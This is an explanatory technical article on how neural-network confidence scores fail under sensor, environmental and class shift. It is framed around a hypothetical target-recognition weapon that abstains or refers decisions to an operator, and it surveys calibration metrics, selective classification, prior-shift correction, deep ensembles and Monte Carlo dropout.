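# Reliability of neural network uncertainty estimates under sensor and environmental shift

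## How a network's confidence decides whether a weapon acts

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as tank, truck or car. It also gives a confidence between 0 and 1, which is the probability it assigns to the class it has chosen. Defence researchers build such classifiers for automatic target recognition, which means identifying objects of military interest in camera, infrared or radar data. A designer could use the confidence as a safeguard by building a weapon that holds fire, or refers the decision to a human operator, whenever the confidence falls below a set value.

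The safeguard works only if the network's confidence falls when its accuracy does. Developers usually test a network on images similar to those it was trained on. On a battlefield, the weather, terrain, sensor settings and opponent's behaviour may all differ from those in the training images, and accuracy then tends to drop. If confidence drops too, the weapon abstains more often, but if confidence stays high, the weapon acts on wrong answers and the confidence score gives no sign of the errors.

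The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) describes work with university partners to train networks to be right when they report high confidence. The intended application is aided target recognition, in which software helps a person find targets. Operators of old radar screens knew what a dot meant, but a system that merges many subtle signals may label something a tank without making clear why, or how confident the label is. *On Uncertainty and Robustness in Large-Scale Intelligent Data Fusion Systems* (Marlin, Abdelzaher and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the announcement, develops a framework for reasoning about where uncertainty comes from in such systems.

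All of this is research, and practice seems to have lagged behind it. Moore (2023), in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, a concept paper from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, wrote that most battlefield uses of computer vision did not measure uncertainty. The weapon in the example below is therefore hypothetical, but one could design it from published methods.

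### From image to decision

Suppose an infrared camera on the weapon picks up a vehicle. Software crops the image to the vehicle and resizes it to fit the network. The resized image can contain very little detail. In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) shrank the infrared images in a US Army dataset to 32 by 32 pixels. The network passes the pixels through its layers, and the last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. Say the scores are 4 for tank, 2 for artillery vehicle, 1 for pickup truck and 0 for SUV.

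Logits can take any value, including negative ones. The softmax function turns them into numbers that look like probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

Here z(k) is the logit of class k, and the sum is over all classes. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. The four logits become 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, so the network answers "tank" with confidence 0.83.

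The formula doesn't guarantee that 83 of every 100 such answers are right. Slides from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describe the output "probabilities" of machine learning as "notional" because nothing ties them to the underlying distribution.

The weapon now compares 0.83 with its abstention threshold, the confidence below which it does not act on its own answer. With a threshold of 0.9, it abstains. Cuellar and colleagues include a similar step in their recogniser, but they test a combined score instead of the plain softmax confidence. A second network scores how well the object fits each known class, and the software multiplies those scores by the class probabilities. If the highest product falls below a threshold T, the software labels the object "unknown". The user sets T to balance missed targets against false alarms.

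A weapon that abstains can leave the object alone or refer it to a human, and a single threshold does not distinguish the two. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) separates them by using two thresholds for a yes-or-no question. The system accepts a case if its score reaches the upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a human reviewer. The paper's examples are civilian (fraud detection, medical triage, content moderation), but the scheme can also apply to weapons. If the question is "is this a military target?", the weapon engages when the score is high, passes the object by when it is low, and refers it to the operator when it is in between. Referral has a counterpart in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires a weapon that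 cannot complete an engagement within its commander's intentions to end it or obtain operator input. The White House has since ordered the Pentagon to review that policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

### Calibration and how to score it

Muric and Minton calculate the expected number of wrong automatic acceptances by adding up 1 − p, where p is the network's score, over all cases above the upper threshold. If a hundred vehicles each score 0.95, the formula predicts five mistakes. This prediction assumes that the scores are perfectly calibrated. (The framework also assumes that the human reviewer is infallible.) If only 80 of the hundred vehicles are really military, the weapon makes twenty mistakes at the same threshold, without consulting the operator about any of them.

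Calibration means agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, a network is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A network is overconfident on a set of inputs if its average confidence there exceeds its accuracy. No finite test can check the formula at every value of p, so in practice testers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

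ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n the total number, acc(m) the share of correct answers in the bin and conf(m) the bin's average confidence. Here are ten invented predictions in two bins:

| Bin | Confidence and result of each answer | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.40 wrong, 0.45 right, 0.45 wrong, 0.50 right | 0.45 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.05 |
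| Above 0.5 | 0.80 right, 0.85 wrong, 0.90 right, 0.95 right, 0.95 right, 0.95 wrong | 0.90 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.23 |

The ECE is (4/10) × 0.05 + (6/10) × 0.233 = 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.16. Over all ten answers the average confidence is 0.72 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the network is overconfident by 0.12. This is less than the ECE because the network is slightly underconfident in the lower bin, which partly offsets its overconfidence in the upper bin. The upper bin, where a weapon would act, contributes 0.14 of the 0.16.

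Two other scores look at one image at a time. The Brier score uses the probabilities of all the classes, while log loss uses only the probability of the true one. For an image whose true class is t, among K classes,

Brier score = (1/K) × Σₖ (p(k) − y(k))², where y(k) is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest

log loss = −ln p(t)

Testers then average the scores over the test set, and lower is better. In the example, the Brier score is 0.01 and the log loss 0.19 if the vehicle really is a tank, but 0.41 and 3.19 if it is a pickup truck. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, list this sensitivity to extreme probabilities as a drawback, though testers might well want it when evaluating a weapon.

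Both are proper scoring rules, so their expected value is best when the network reports the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A network that gave every image the overall class frequencies could have a perfect ECE, even though its output would contain no information about the vehicle in a particular image.

### Coverage and selective risk

A classifier that may decline to answer needs measures of its own. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g). The function f gives the class, and g gives 1 if the system should answer and 0 if it should abstain. In the simplest case g(x) is 1 whenever the confidence reaches the threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

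coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[error(x) × g(x)] / coverage

In the table above, a network that answers every time has coverage 1 and an error rate of 0.40. A threshold of 0.8 lowers coverage to 0.6 and selective risk to 0.33, and a threshold of 0.9 lowers them to 0.4 and 0.25. Abstaining therefore helps, but the four answers that pass the 0.9 threshold have an average confidence of 0.94. An operator who trusted that figure would expect an error rate of about 6%, roughly a quarter of the actual 25%.

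Geifman and El-Yaniv avoid this problem with a method that does not need calibrated confidence. They use labelled examples to find a threshold at which the error rate stays under a target with high probability. The softmax output only has to rank the images, with likelier mistakes lower down. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. For a target of at most 1% error, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, the network had an error rate of 0.92% on fresh test images while still answering 79% of them.

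The proof behind the guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution. A designer who sets the confidence threshold at 0.9 to get 90% accuracy relies on the network being calibrated. If the designer chooses the threshold from test results instead, the choice relies on test conditions resembling those on the battlefield. Either threshold can fail to give the expected accuracy when conditions change.

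### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network's uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. At long range, a tank and a self-propelled gun may cover the same dozen pixels, and the network could not learn to tell them apart from more images of that quality. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the network's own lack of knowledge, for instance when all the tanks in its training images were in deserts and it must now identify one in snow. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes the two by whether they can be reduced, since more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Building on this, Moore proposes that soldiers collect and label images where the model is unsure and then retrain it.

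The two kinds of uncertainty also have different remedies. A closer look or a second sensor may settle an ambiguous image, but neither will necessarily help a network that has not learned how snow changes a tank's appearance. A single softmax output does not distinguish the two cases, since either could produce probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. A network may also assign a probability of 0.95 to a label for an object unlike anything in its training data.

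### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a network is trained and those in which it is used. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not. On a battlefield, for example, fog obscures the outline of a tank, but the correct label is still "tank." Ovadia and colleagues imitated this kind of change by distorting test photographs in 16 ways at five levels of intensity. They wrote that uncertainty should ideally rise as accuracy falls.

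In prior shift, the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. Suppose a network was trained on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, and its confidence of 0.9 in "military" is correct for that mix. It is then used on a road where one vehicle in ten is military. By Bayes' rule, the correct confidence is now 0.5, because the image favors "military" by nine to one and the traffic mix favors "civilian" by nine to one. The network can't detect the new mix from a single image, so it will still report 0.9, and half of the classifications it makes at that confidence will be wrong.

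Unknown-class shift introduces objects from classes the network was not trained on. Softmax gives the known classes scores that sum to 1 whatever the image shows, so the network always assigns an unfamiliar vehicle to a known class, and only low confidence can signal the error. Cuellar and colleagues tested for this by training a network on seven of the eleven classes in the Army dataset and then showing it the other four. These included the T-72 tank as well as pickups and SUVs, so an unknown object could be a military or a civilian vehicle.

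Several conditions can change at once in the field. Moore lists weather, dust, new cameras, different image resolutions and camouflage among the things that can disrupt a model there, and a move to a new front could bring several of these, as well as different traffic and unfamiliar vehicles.

### Five ways to produce a better number

Each of the methods below changes how the network arrives at its uncertainty.

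- **Deep ensembles** train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities, with disagreement between the networks as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** runs one network many times on the same image, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and uses the average and spread of the answers.
- **Temperature scaling** divides all the logits by one number, fitted on labelled images outside the training set, so that a temperature of 2 would lower the confidence in the example from 0.83 to 0.58 and leave the answer "tank" unchanged.
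- **Conformal prediction** replaces the single answer with a set of classes, and uses labelled examples to make the set large enough to contain the true class in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.
- **Evidential networks** output a distribution over possible class probabilities, which, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, is meant to make uncertainty grow where training data was scarce.

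*Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a DAIS summary of work by the Army Research Laboratory and Cardiff University, suggests that target classification systems could use the evidential approach to alert decision makers when the systems' recommendations are no longer reliable, possibly because the surroundings have changed since training. The researchers had tried their initial methods on simulated and academic data, and suitable military datasets still had to be developed.

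## Why confidence stays high when accuracy falls

A network learns its answers and its confidence together, from the same labelled images. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the log loss, on those images. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the log loss on an image from 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps raising confidence even after the network classifies every training image correctly. The loss includes only the training images, so the network's confidence on any other image, such as one of a snow-covered tank absent from the training set, is a by-product of fitting them.

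### Far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large family of networks can produce near-certain predictions on inputs far from the training data. These networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Convolutional, residual and pooling layers preserve this property, so many standard image classifiers belong to the family.

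The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a growing number α.

1. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the growing input eventually stays in one of them for good.
2. In that last region the logit of class k is α⟨v(k), x⟩ + a(k), where v(k) and a(k) are fixed. The class with the largest ⟨v(k), x⟩ pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
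3. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the confidence approaches 1.

If there are two classes and their logits differ by α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 only doubles the α needed to reach the same confidence. An abstention threshold doesn't catch inputs with large α either, because their confidence is above it.

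The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights v(k) in the last region, which is a weak condition, and it holds for almost every direction x rather than all of them. More importantly, it assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, so the theorem does not directly cover real images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave it 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they brought the pixels back into the valid range, 99.9% of the noise images still got a confidence above 95%.

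In one study, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Training the network to give low confidence on noise reduced its average confidence on house numbers to 0.26, but on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of other everyday things, it stayed at 0.76. Unfamiliar vehicles probably resemble a target recogniser's training images more than noise does, so the results on photographs matter more for a weapon, and this training may do little to lower confidence on such vehicles.

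Some evidence points the other way. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets and found that predictions tended towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best prediction possible without using the input, which for a classifier is the mix of classes in its training set. They attribute this to trained weights responding strongly to only a few patterns of features. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output. Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors, were an exception.

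The two findings are compatible, since Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit and Kang and colleagues mostly studied shifts such as rotation, noise and changes of artistic style. But predictions that drift towards the class proportions in the training data have low confidence only if those proportions are roughly even. If 90% of the training vehicles were military, a network that has stopped responding to the image will output "military" with confidence 0.9. Kang and colleagues show that the choice of loss can help. They trained networks to predict a reward for each action, with +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On CIFAR-10, a network that ignores the image should predict −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the trained network did abstain more often as the images got noisier.

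### Features that barely change

A useful classifier gives the same answer for a tank in sun or shade, from the left or the right, so training favours features that vary little with lighting or viewpoint. The network computes its confidence from those features, so if fog or blur hardly changes them, the confidence hardly changes either. The answer can still be wrong, because a small change in the features is sometimes enough to cross the boundary between two classes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found that rigid features correlate with overconfidence in satellite-image models, though they do not claim to have shown the cause.

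The same insensitivity is a problem when a clear image shows a new variant of a known class. A network might learn "tank" from two models of tank and then be shown a third. "Tank" is still the right answer, so this isn't unknown-class shift. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) studied the civilian equivalent by training networks on broad categories and withholding some of the subtypes. In one test with 26 categories of man-made objects, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 84% on familiar subtypes to 45% on new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 88% to 72%.

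Su and colleagues think that a network trained only on broad labels merges the subtypes of each category in its feature space, so that a new subtype lands among the old ones. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the new subtypes were slightly closer to the training features than the familiar ones were, by a common measure of distance. More varied training data helped somewhat. With the number of images per category held fixed, training on four subtypes per category instead of one reduced the extra calibration error on new subtypes from 31 to 23 percentage points.

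Confidence falls more when an image is visibly damaged than when it shows an unfamiliar subtype. Su and colleagues distorted images of familiar subtypes until accuracy had fallen by as much as it did on new subtypes. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points under distortion and 9.9 points on new subtypes. Even the larger drop was much smaller than the loss of accuracy. The size of this gap depends on the type of distortion. Among the 19 distortions of CIFAR-10 covered in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), noise caused the most overconfidence, leaving confidence 0.38 above accuracy on average.

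### Information the image has lost

Sometimes no network could do better. Suppose fog turns every vehicle into the same grey blob, and 60% of the blobs are tanks and 40% are trucks. The best possible classifier answers "tank" every time and is wrong 40% of the time. Fano's inequality is the general version of this limit:

H(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the class Y once the image X is known, e is the error rate, K is the number of classes, and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). For the blobs, H(Y|X) is 0.97 bits and the last term is zero, so e must be at least 0.4.

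A network that reports 0.9 for "tank" on these blobs has an expected Brier score of 0.33. Lowering the confidence to 0.6 improves the score to 0.24, the best any correction can achieve. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) defines calibration error as the part of the score that the best possible post-processing removes, here 0.09, and refinement error as the part that remains, here 0.24. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) points out that no function applied to a classifier's output can reduce refinement error, though a bad one can increase it. Recalibration therefore can't make the weapon better at telling tanks from trucks in fog. It can only make the confidence match the accuracy, and at 0.6 the weapon would abstain.

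The network can also discard information. An image may contain a detail that determines the correct answer, but *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows that recalibration can't recover information lost when the network compressed the image into a score. A better network would help in this case, unlike in the case of the grey blobs.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with 6. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 both times. Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the available evidence, but this seems slightly too strong given his figures. Some confidence scores did drop with 6 frames, so at the same confidence threshold, coverage (the share of questions answered) fell from 63.7% to 53.7%,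 which kept the error rate at about 9%.

### The same image in different traffic

In prior shift the image can be perfectly clear and the features perfectly good, and the confidence is still wrong. Bayes' rule in terms of odds shows why:

P(military | image) / P(civilian | image) = L × P(military) / P(civilian)

L is the likelihood ratio, P(image | military) / P(image | civilian), which measures how strongly the image favours "military". In the earlier example, half the training vehicles were military, so the prior odds were 1 and L equals the odds the classifier reports, which are 9 for a confidence of 0.9. On the road where one vehicle in ten is military, L is still 9 but the prior odds are 1/9, so the correct confidence is 0.5.

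The same calculation for other confidences gives:

| Reported confidence in "military" | L | True probability on the new road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.92 |

The weapon's threshold would have to be a reported confidence of 0.988 for classifications at that threshold to be correct 90% of the time. At a reported confidence of 0.8, "civilian" is the better answer.

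For any number of classes, the correction multiplies each probability by the ratio of new to old class frequency and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_new(k | x) = w(k) p_old(k | x) / Σⱼ w(j) p_old(j | x), with w(k) = p_new(k) / p_old(k)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives this by assuming that p(x | k), the distribution of images within each class, stays the same. That assumption fails if the opponent starts camouflaging its vehicles. The appendix to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reaches the same formula but states that p(k | x) stays the same, which can't be right, since that is the quantity the formula corrects.

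The correction also requires knowing the new mix of vehicles, which a unit may only be able to guess. If the operators believed that one vehicle in four was military when the real figure was one in ten, they would correct 0.9 to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

### Wrong level and wrong ranking

Confidence can fail in two ways that need different repairs. Its level can be wrong, meaning that average confidence is higher or lower than accuracy. Or its ranking can be wrong, meaning that the network doesn't give higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right. Here are two invented networks that report the same five confidences:

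| Confidence | Confidence minus 0.35 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.64 | right | right |
| 0.97 | 0.62 | right | wrong |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | right | right |
| 0.93 | 0.58 | wrong | wrong |
| 0.91 | 0.56 | wrong | right |

Both networks have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.60. Subtracting 0.35 from every confidence removes the overconfidence in both. But if each network answers only on its three most confident images, A makes no mistakes and B makes one, both before and after the correction. The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, which is no better than chance.

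This holds for any monotone correction, one that never changes the order of the scores. The most confident 60% of images are therefore the same before and after the correction, and so are the errors among them. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this argument to show that monotone calibration leaves selective accuracy unchanged at every level of coverage. Calibration can still make a weapon with a fixed threshold safer, because lower scores make the weapon act less often. On network B, though, the designer would have to give up a lot of coverage to gain very little accuracy.

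Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are more than two classes, because it can change how images rank by confidence. For example, an image with logits 1.5, 0, −10 and −10 has a confidence of 0.82, and one with logits 2.7, 0, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.83. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.68 and 0.56, which reverses their ranking. Rabanser and Papernot found that such changes have little effect in practice. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE but hardly improved the networks' ability to abstain on images they would misclassify.

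Prior shift mostly makes confidences too high or too low. Correcting for it lowers the confidence of every "military" answer but keeps those answers in the same order. The order between classes does change, since "civilian" at 0.9 rises to 0.988 while "military" at 0.9 falls to 0.5, so one curve applied to all confidences would not be enough. If an unfamiliar object gets a higher confidence than a real tank, the ranking itself is wrong, and lowering all the scores leaves the object above the tank.

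Su and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on familiar subtypes reduced the calibration error on new ones by 18% to 57%. A temperature fitted on the new subtypes removed most of the gap, but a deployed system couldn't identify which images to use it on. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones also fell on new subtypes, by 0.15 to 0.18 on most datasets, and rescaling the confidence can't undo that.

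Better ranking has to come from information that the original confidence doesn't contain. Rabanser and Papernot got the largest improvement from ensembles of five networks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests another source, how stable the network's answer is when the image is slightly altered. On distorted images, stability was worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.737 against 0.815. Combining stability measures with confidence did help under noise, but only when the combination was fitted on labelled examples of the same kind of noise.

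## Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Two networks trained on the same images can agree on almost all of them and still disagree about a tank in snow, because the training data didn't determine how to classify it. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both measure this kind of disagreement, which a single softmax output can't show. They produce the networks in different ways, so they need different amounts of memory and time.

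### The two algorithms

A deep ensemble works like this:

1. Choose one network design and one training set.
2. Train M copies separately, each from different random starting weights and with the images in a different random order.
3. Pass the new image through all M networks.
4. Average their probabilities for each class: p̄(k) = (1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ(k).
5. Answer with the class that has the highest average, and report that average as the confidence.

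Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, which reduces overfitting, and developers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Train one network with dropout.
2. Pass the new image through it T times, with a new random selection of units switched off each time.
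3. Average the T sets of probabilities and answer as an ensemble would.

Monte Carlo dropout requires no retraining if the network already uses dropout. Gal and Ghahramani suggested that a system could pass inputs with uncertain predictions to a human, for instance in a post office that sorts letters by zip code.

### Disagreement and ambiguity

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

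H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ p(k)

The entropy of the averaged probabilities splits into two parts, a decomposition that Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, use to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + I

The first part is the mean entropy of the individual members, and it stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the class and the choice of network, and it stands for epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Here are three invented ensembles of five, choosing between "tank" and "truck" (entropies in bits, rounded):

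| Members' probabilities of "tank" | Average | H(p̄) | Mean entropy | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.003 |

With an abstention threshold of 0.9, a weapon using only one of the first three networks in the top row would act, but the ensemble abstains. The mutual information suggests that this uncertainty comes from gaps in what the networks learned. The middle row has the same average, but its networks all give similar, uncertain predictions, which suggests that the image is ambiguous and that a closer look might help.

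In the bottom row, the weapon acts whether or not the vehicle is a tank. If the vehicle is a kind of truck missing from the training set, all five networks are wrong and their output doesn't show the error. Training the networks separately doesn't make their mistakes independent, because they all use the same training images.

Disagreement also determines how much the ensemble gains. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, a study of El Niño forecasts, use the following identity, written here with the Brier score averaged over classes:

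mean Brier score of members − Brier score of ensemble = (1/MK) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢ(k) − p̄(k))²

The right-hand side doesn't involve the true class. In the top row, the ensemble's Brier score is 0.07 better than its members' average, whether the vehicle is a tank or a truck. In the bottom row, it is 0.0002 better. An ensemble's Brier score therefore can't be worse than its members' average, but it is barely better when the members make the same mistake.

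McAfee and Barnes also tested how ensemble disagreement and mean entropy behave under covariate shift. They trained ensembles of 100 networks on simulated climate data, including one ensemble trained only on the years 1850 to 1949, and tested them on simulations running to 2098. As the climate moved away from the training years, errors and disagreement both grew for forecasts of every length. Mean entropy was less dependable, because it fell slightly for forecasts more than about ten months ahead even though those forecasts had become worse. A low mean entropy in new conditions is therefore poor evidence that an image is clear. Disagreement also had limits, since it rose by similar amounts for every starting state of the Pacific, while accuracy fell most for forecasts that started from La Niña.

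### The benchmark of 2019

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods under shift. They tested plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, and Monte Carlo dropout, either throughout the network or in the last layer only. They also tested stochastic variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight, in the same two forms. Their data were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), newsgroup posts, advertising clicks and bacterial DNA. They applied 16 distortions at five intensities to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, producing 80 distorted versions of each. For these images, Monte Carlo dropout averaged predictions over 128 passes per image.

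Each cell in the table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE across the distorted versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057, 0.127, 0.288 | 0.057, 0.102, 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022, 0.049, 0.180 | 0.031, 0.072, 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021, 0.034, 0.174 | 0.017, 0.043, 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031, 0.037, 0.110 | 0.022, 0.032, 0.053 |

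The ensemble's advantage was largest at the upper quartile, where the other methods did worst. Dropout did slightly better than the ensemble at the lower quartile on both datasets. Ensembles also had the highest accuracy on distorted photographs. Five networks gave most of the gain, though increasing the ensemble to 50 still helped. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come simply from its size.

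A low ECE did not always mean better predictions. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the single network's median ECE, but its median Brier score (here summed over the classes) was slightly worse, at 0.754 against 0.733.

The ranking of the methods also varied by dataset. Variational inference ranked first on shifted digits but was hard to train on larger problems. On the advertising data, dropout had the lowest median ECE, at 0.085, compared with 0.097 for the single network and 0.100 for the ensemble.

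The DNA test is the closest to unknown-class shift. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on DNA that also included 60 other classes. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their answers with confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. A weapon that acted only at that confidence, and was no more accurate, would be wrong more than a third of the time it acted.

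### Newer tests and cheaper ensembles

More recent experiments confirm the ranking and show how much error remains. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images and at the highest level of distortion:

| Method | Accuracy, clean → distorted | ECE, clean → distorted | Disagreement, clean → distorted |
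|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.941 → 0.558 | 0.034 → 0.323 | none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.936 → 0.578 | 0.021 → 0.251 | 0.022 → 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.952 → 0.575 | 0.007 → 0.206 | 0.037 → 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.938 → 0.547 | 0.032 → 0.308 | 0.002 → 0.008 |

The deep ensemble is almost perfectly calibrated on clean images, but its expected calibration error is about thirty times higher on distorted ones. It classified 57.5% of the distorted images correctly, with an average confidence of about 0.78 if nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence. Disagreement among its members rose almost fivefold under distortion, but its confidence fell too little. The AUROC for distinguishing photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images was 0.924 for the deep ensemble, 0.893 for the single network and 0.884 for dropout.

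BatchEnsemble, the last method in the table, is an attempt to get an ensemble for little more than the price of one network. All members share one weight matrix W per layer, and member i multiplies it entry by entry by a small matrix built from two vectors of its own:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 266,240. But in Zamyatin and colleagues' tests, the BatchEnsemble members hardly ever disagreed. In a further experiment on handwritten digits, the members' weights were nearly identical, and the method performed much like a single network.

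Blørstad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on tabular data and time series, where BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles and beat dropout. In one test, they trained models to predict Californian house prices, withholding cases with extreme values of two input features. On the withheld cases, BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble both had a typical error of about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted variance due to disagreement between ensemble members rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. Since the mean squared error was about 0.03, both overstated their uncertainty, the deep ensemble by much more.

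Zamyatin and colleagues used smaller networks and shorter training than the original BatchEnsemble study, and they think this largely explains why that study got better results on images. Target recognition is an image task, so the negative result from Zamyatin and colleagues is the more relevant one for a weapon. A designer could check for the problem directly by measuring how often the ensemble's members disagree on distorted images.

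The published use closest to a weapon is probably *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles* (2022). It uses deep ensembles to detect drones in camera images, a task in which birds easily trigger false alarms. On images collected in the field, the ensemble gave low uncertainty for ordinary test images and high uncertainty for shifted ones, and it stayed accurate. However, the researchers made the shifted images by perturbing ordinary test images, so the result is little evidence of how the ensemble would perform with a new site, a new season or a new type of drone.

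### Whether averaging calibrates

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, question whether ensembles are well calibrated in general, as Ovadia and colleagues' results suggest. They argue that averaging merely lowers confidence. The ensemble's confidence is the average of its members' probabilities for one class, and no member gives that class more than its own highest probability, so the ensemble can't be more confident than its members are on average. Its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Together, these effects improve calibration if the members were overconfident and worsen it if they were already calibrated.

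For two classes, with y equal to 1 or 0 and p the probability of 1, they measure the deviation from calibration as

DC(p) = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

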